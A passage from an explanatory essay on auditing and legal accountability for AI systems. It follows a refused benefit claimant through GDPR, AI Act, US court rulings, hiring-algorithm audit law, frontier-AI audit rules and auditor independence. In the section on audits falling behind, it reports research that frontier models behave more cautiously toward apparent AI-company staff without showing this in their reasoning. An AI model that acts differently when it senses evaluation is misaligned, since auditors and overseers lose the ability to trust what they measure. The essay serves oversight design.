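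Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This falls between *Loomis*, where the formula stayed secret and the judge got a warning, and Houston, where the judge's remedy for secrecy was to stop using the scores. The approach works only if the authority has people who can understand what the company hands over.

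The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Suppliers must build these systems to log events automatically. Both suppliers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and guard against relying on it too much. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

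Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

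### Which claims can be checked, and by whom?

These rules cover different claims and give the evidence to different people:

| Rule or ruling | What it helps to check | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Execution, including whether the data were right | The teacher, if the district wants to rely on the score |
| *Loomis* | The information that went into the score | The defendant |
| English presumption | Nothing, unless there is evidence of a fault; then execution | The defendant and the court, if they can get the records |
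| *Daubert* and Rule 702 | Correctness, mostly as a general error rate | The judge and the opposing party |
| Draft Rule 707 | Correctness and repeatability | The judge and the opposing party |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Grounds | The affected person; a regulator or court where there are trade secrets |
| AI Act logs | Execution | The supplier, the organisation using the system, and regulators |
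| AI Act right to an explanation | Grounds, in outline | The affected person |

The repeatability claim gets the least attention. Only the note to draft Rule 707 directly addresses whether someone could reproduce an output, and that rule may never take effect. The logs required by the AI Act would help with a rerun, but the logging duty doesn't require suppliers to keep old models available.

The rights to an explanation are wider but easier to satisfy badly. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied", which a made-up rationale would not satisfy. But the customer would have trouble detecting a made-up rationale, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the system that produced the score.

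### What the refused claimant could demand

In the United States, the claimant could argue that she is in the same position as Houston's teachers, since she can't verify a secret score that a public body used against her. Her case would be harder because the teachers already had jobs to lose, while she is applying for a benefit she has never received. A court would first have to decide whether the Constitution protected her claim. The agency would also say that the score was only one factor. Its records might undermine that defence if they showed that officials almost never approved a claim with a high score.

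The English presumption would matter if the agency prosecuted her for exaggerating her disability and used the chain's output as evidence. She could use her copy of the consultant's letter to challenge the walking distance, but she would have nothing similar to use against the risk score.

The GDPR would probably help her most. Because an official released her letter, the decision might not count as solely automated, but under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself could count as an automated decision if the official relied on it heavily. She could then ask how her data had affected the score, and a counterfactual answer that mentioned her postcode would show her what to contest.

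Her most useful rights might be simpler ones: to get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about her, and to have inaccurate data corrected. The GDPR grants these whether or not a computer made the decision. The copy should include the facts the first system extracted, so she could see the figure of 200 metres and ask the agency to correct it. A correction would not overturn the refusal by itself, but it would give her strong evidence for an appeal.

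The AI Act's duties may not apply to the system that made that mistake. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The supplier of the extraction system could argue that its product does only this. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the risk score would almost certainly remain high-risk. The agency might then have to log and oversee the risk score but not the extraction system that misread the letter.

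## What would an independent audit need?

The claimant can use her legal rights to obtain records, but she would struggle to make use of most of them. A log of the scoring system's activity means little to someone without technical training, and the supplier would refuse to show her the model's weights or other people's files. An auditor could examine the logs, weights and files on her behalf and publish a conclusion.

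In a 2026 proposal about developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. The claimant would then have to trust the auditor, so it matters whether the auditor is well placed to find mistakes and free to report them.

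An audit doesn't correct anything by itself. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that audits produce information, which regulators, courts or campaigners have to understand and act on. An auditor might find that the extraction system misread one handwritten letter in five, but the claimant would benefit only if somebody made the agency reopen its refusals. The auditor probably wouldn't have examined her own file.

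### Conditions for a useful audit

Sending queries to a system leaves much of it hidden, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the inside of the model, training processes, governance records and information about how the company uses its computing power. But documents may not be enough. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. An engineer at the extraction supplier, for example, might mention early on that the system has trouble with faxes. An auditor of the whole chain would need this kind of access at every company involved.

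The auditor must also be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a firm that accepts a narrow scope, tests a developer's safety controls and issues a favourable report. Customers might mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system, and the firm's objectivity would be doubtful if it had helped design those controls. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

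An audit team must be competent as well as independent. Chiodo argues that it needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. For the benefit chain, the team would need machine-learning engineers, a doctor and someone who knows benefits law.

The auditor and the company also need to know in advance what counts as passing. Companies shouldn't choose the measures themselves, and auditors who improvise may reach different verdicts on the same system. But if the company knows the exact test, it can train its system to pass. One compromise would be to publish the measure and the threshold, such as misreading no more than 1% of handwritten letters, and keep the test letters secret.

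Finally, an audit has to expire, since its results may not hold after the supplier updates the system. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors could periodically review matters that change slowly, such as management, review again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

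### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one auditor spent a week reading documents the company selected and the other spent months interviewing staff and running tests. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
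|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | Peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements; a broader look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
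| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the first level, an auditor examining the company that supplies the language model behind the claimant's letter might test the model thoroughly but accept the company's word that its customers use the same model. At the second, the auditor might read internal test results and interview the people who ran the tests, and so discover that the company had published only the favorable results. At the fourth, the auditor would have to check even whether the company's records were complete.

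Most outside assessors still see only what the public can see, which is the lowest level of access. Those who see more usually work under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public.

The upper levels are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know that the company had no undisclosed model and no second set of records. Cryptographic proofs could show which model handled a request, but they are still too slow for the largest models and couldn't show that a company had disclosed everything it was doing. Some information is so sensitive that companies won't hand it over, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would then depend on another black box, which someone would have to check for mistakes and for tampering by the company. Brundage and colleagues want governments,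 companies and philanthropists to fund research on such methods, and the leading developers to try them in pilot audits.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks dealt with similar problems long before language models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. Its central principle was "effective challenge", which means that objective, well-informed people should examine each model critically, identify its limitations and get the bank to make changes.

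The supervisors thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need a reason to find faults, which they are more likely to have if they didn't build the model and their pay doesn't depend on approving it. They also need enough technical skill to argue with the people who built it, and enough authority to make managers listen. Someone auditing an AI system could have full access and independence and still achieve nothing if the company can ignore the report.

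The guidance asked banks to assess whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. It also covered models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier kept the code secret. A bank was supposed to get test results from the supplier, check the model's performance on the bank's own business, and plan for what it would do if the supplier stopped supporting the product. The benefits agency could do the same with its risk score.

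The reviewers could be the bank's own employees, which suggests that an internal check can be useful if the bank protects the people who do it. Diakopoulos similarly thinks the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit responsible. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that AI companies appoint a chief audit executive and combine internal staff with outsiders on the audit team. Companies could then restrict their most sensitive information to some members of the team.

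A benefits agency has less financial reason than a bank to welcome criticism of its models. A bank that lends on the basis of a bad model loses its own money, whereas an agency that wrongly refuses a claimant saves money, at least until the claimant appeals.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is an early test of compulsory AI audits. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the supplier.

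The auditor's main job is to calculate "impact ratios" for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

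This criterion is clear, and different auditors should get the same answer from the same data. But it leaves out most of what a rejected candidate would want to know. A tool that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, so it would look excellent. The required ratios don't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, or whether it discriminates by age or disability.

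Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers called this result "null compliance", because nobody could tell whether an employer that published nothing was exempt or breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such tools, and a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by deciding that its software is just one factor among several, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

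In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The department responsible had relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

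Few audits under New York's law were made public, so the law's failure is little evidence about whether good audits would have helped. It does suggest that enforcing a duty to be audited requires a regulator who knows which organisations the duty applies to. An employer with a bad ratio might also prefer to risk a first fine of at most $500 rather than publish evidence that rejected candidates could use in court.

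### Audit rules for frontier developers

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of developers of frontier AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits. The annual audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

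These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from attack and manage the risks of using their models internally, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The auditor then checks whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, as MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes, and the public gets a summary.

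The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from self-reporting to external verification. That is fair, but the developer still writes much of the standard that the auditor applies, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could fail to meet. The law limits this by listing subjects that the framework must cover, and a weak framework would at least be public. The law also protects employees who disclose violations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers might try a voluntary audit before the first compulsory one.

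At the federal level, audits remain voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess it as well, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

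The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so the auditors could start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

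Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out these audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound, and independence can be defined, as New York did for hiring software.

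| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally required? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| What the auditor assesses | Impact ratios | Compliance with the developer's framework, and its internal controls | Whether the developer's controls work |
| How often | Within a year before use | Every year | No date for finishing |
| Published result | Summary of the ratios | Summary of the audit | None specified in the December deadlines |

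None of these audits would help the benefit claimant much. She isn't applying for a job, and the two measures for frontier developers concern dangerous capabilities and safety controls, not misread letters. Even if an audit found the language model developer's safety practices excellent, the chain could still refuse her claim by mistake.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who is too critical may lose the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements.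 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A regulator could copy most of the experiment's design for the extraction system by having a second team reread a sample of the letters. This wouldn't work for the risk score, because it has no agreed right answer.

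Paying auditors differently may not keep them independent if they grow close to the people they audit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agreed that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it harder to criticise the friends they make there. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, so they can't keep away from staff. Companies could rotate evaluators before they settle in, but would lose what each had learned.

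Amodei's proposal would also let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Readers would have trouble judging whether Anthropic had followed this rule, because they couldn't see what was missing. Brundage and colleagues accept redactions in public reports but would give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with both versions could check that the company had removed only what it was allowed to.

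### Audits that fall behind

An honest auditor can still use poor methods. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but an auditor may not notice them because newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user.

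Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of ordinary use don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Each is right about a different task. An auditor who wants to know how often the benefit chain misreads letters should mix test claims in with the day's real files. Someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with a new model can't wait for an attack to appear in a sample.

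Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or lag behind the industry. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit corporate accounts. The proposed body could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

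The accounting board's record supports the idea but also shows its limits. In 46% of the audits its staff inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors often pick audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower. Without inspections, investors would have had little way to learn of these failures. But the failures occurred after the board had been inspecting auditors for two decades, and those auditors had far more settled standards to work with than AI auditors have.

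Another option is for a government team to do the audits instead of private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new auditing industry could. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and capacity. The case for a government team is also weaker for systems like the benefit chain, because far more than five companies supply such software and the government is often their customer. An auditor who reported to the minister responsible for benefits would have much the same conflict of interest as one paid by the supplier.
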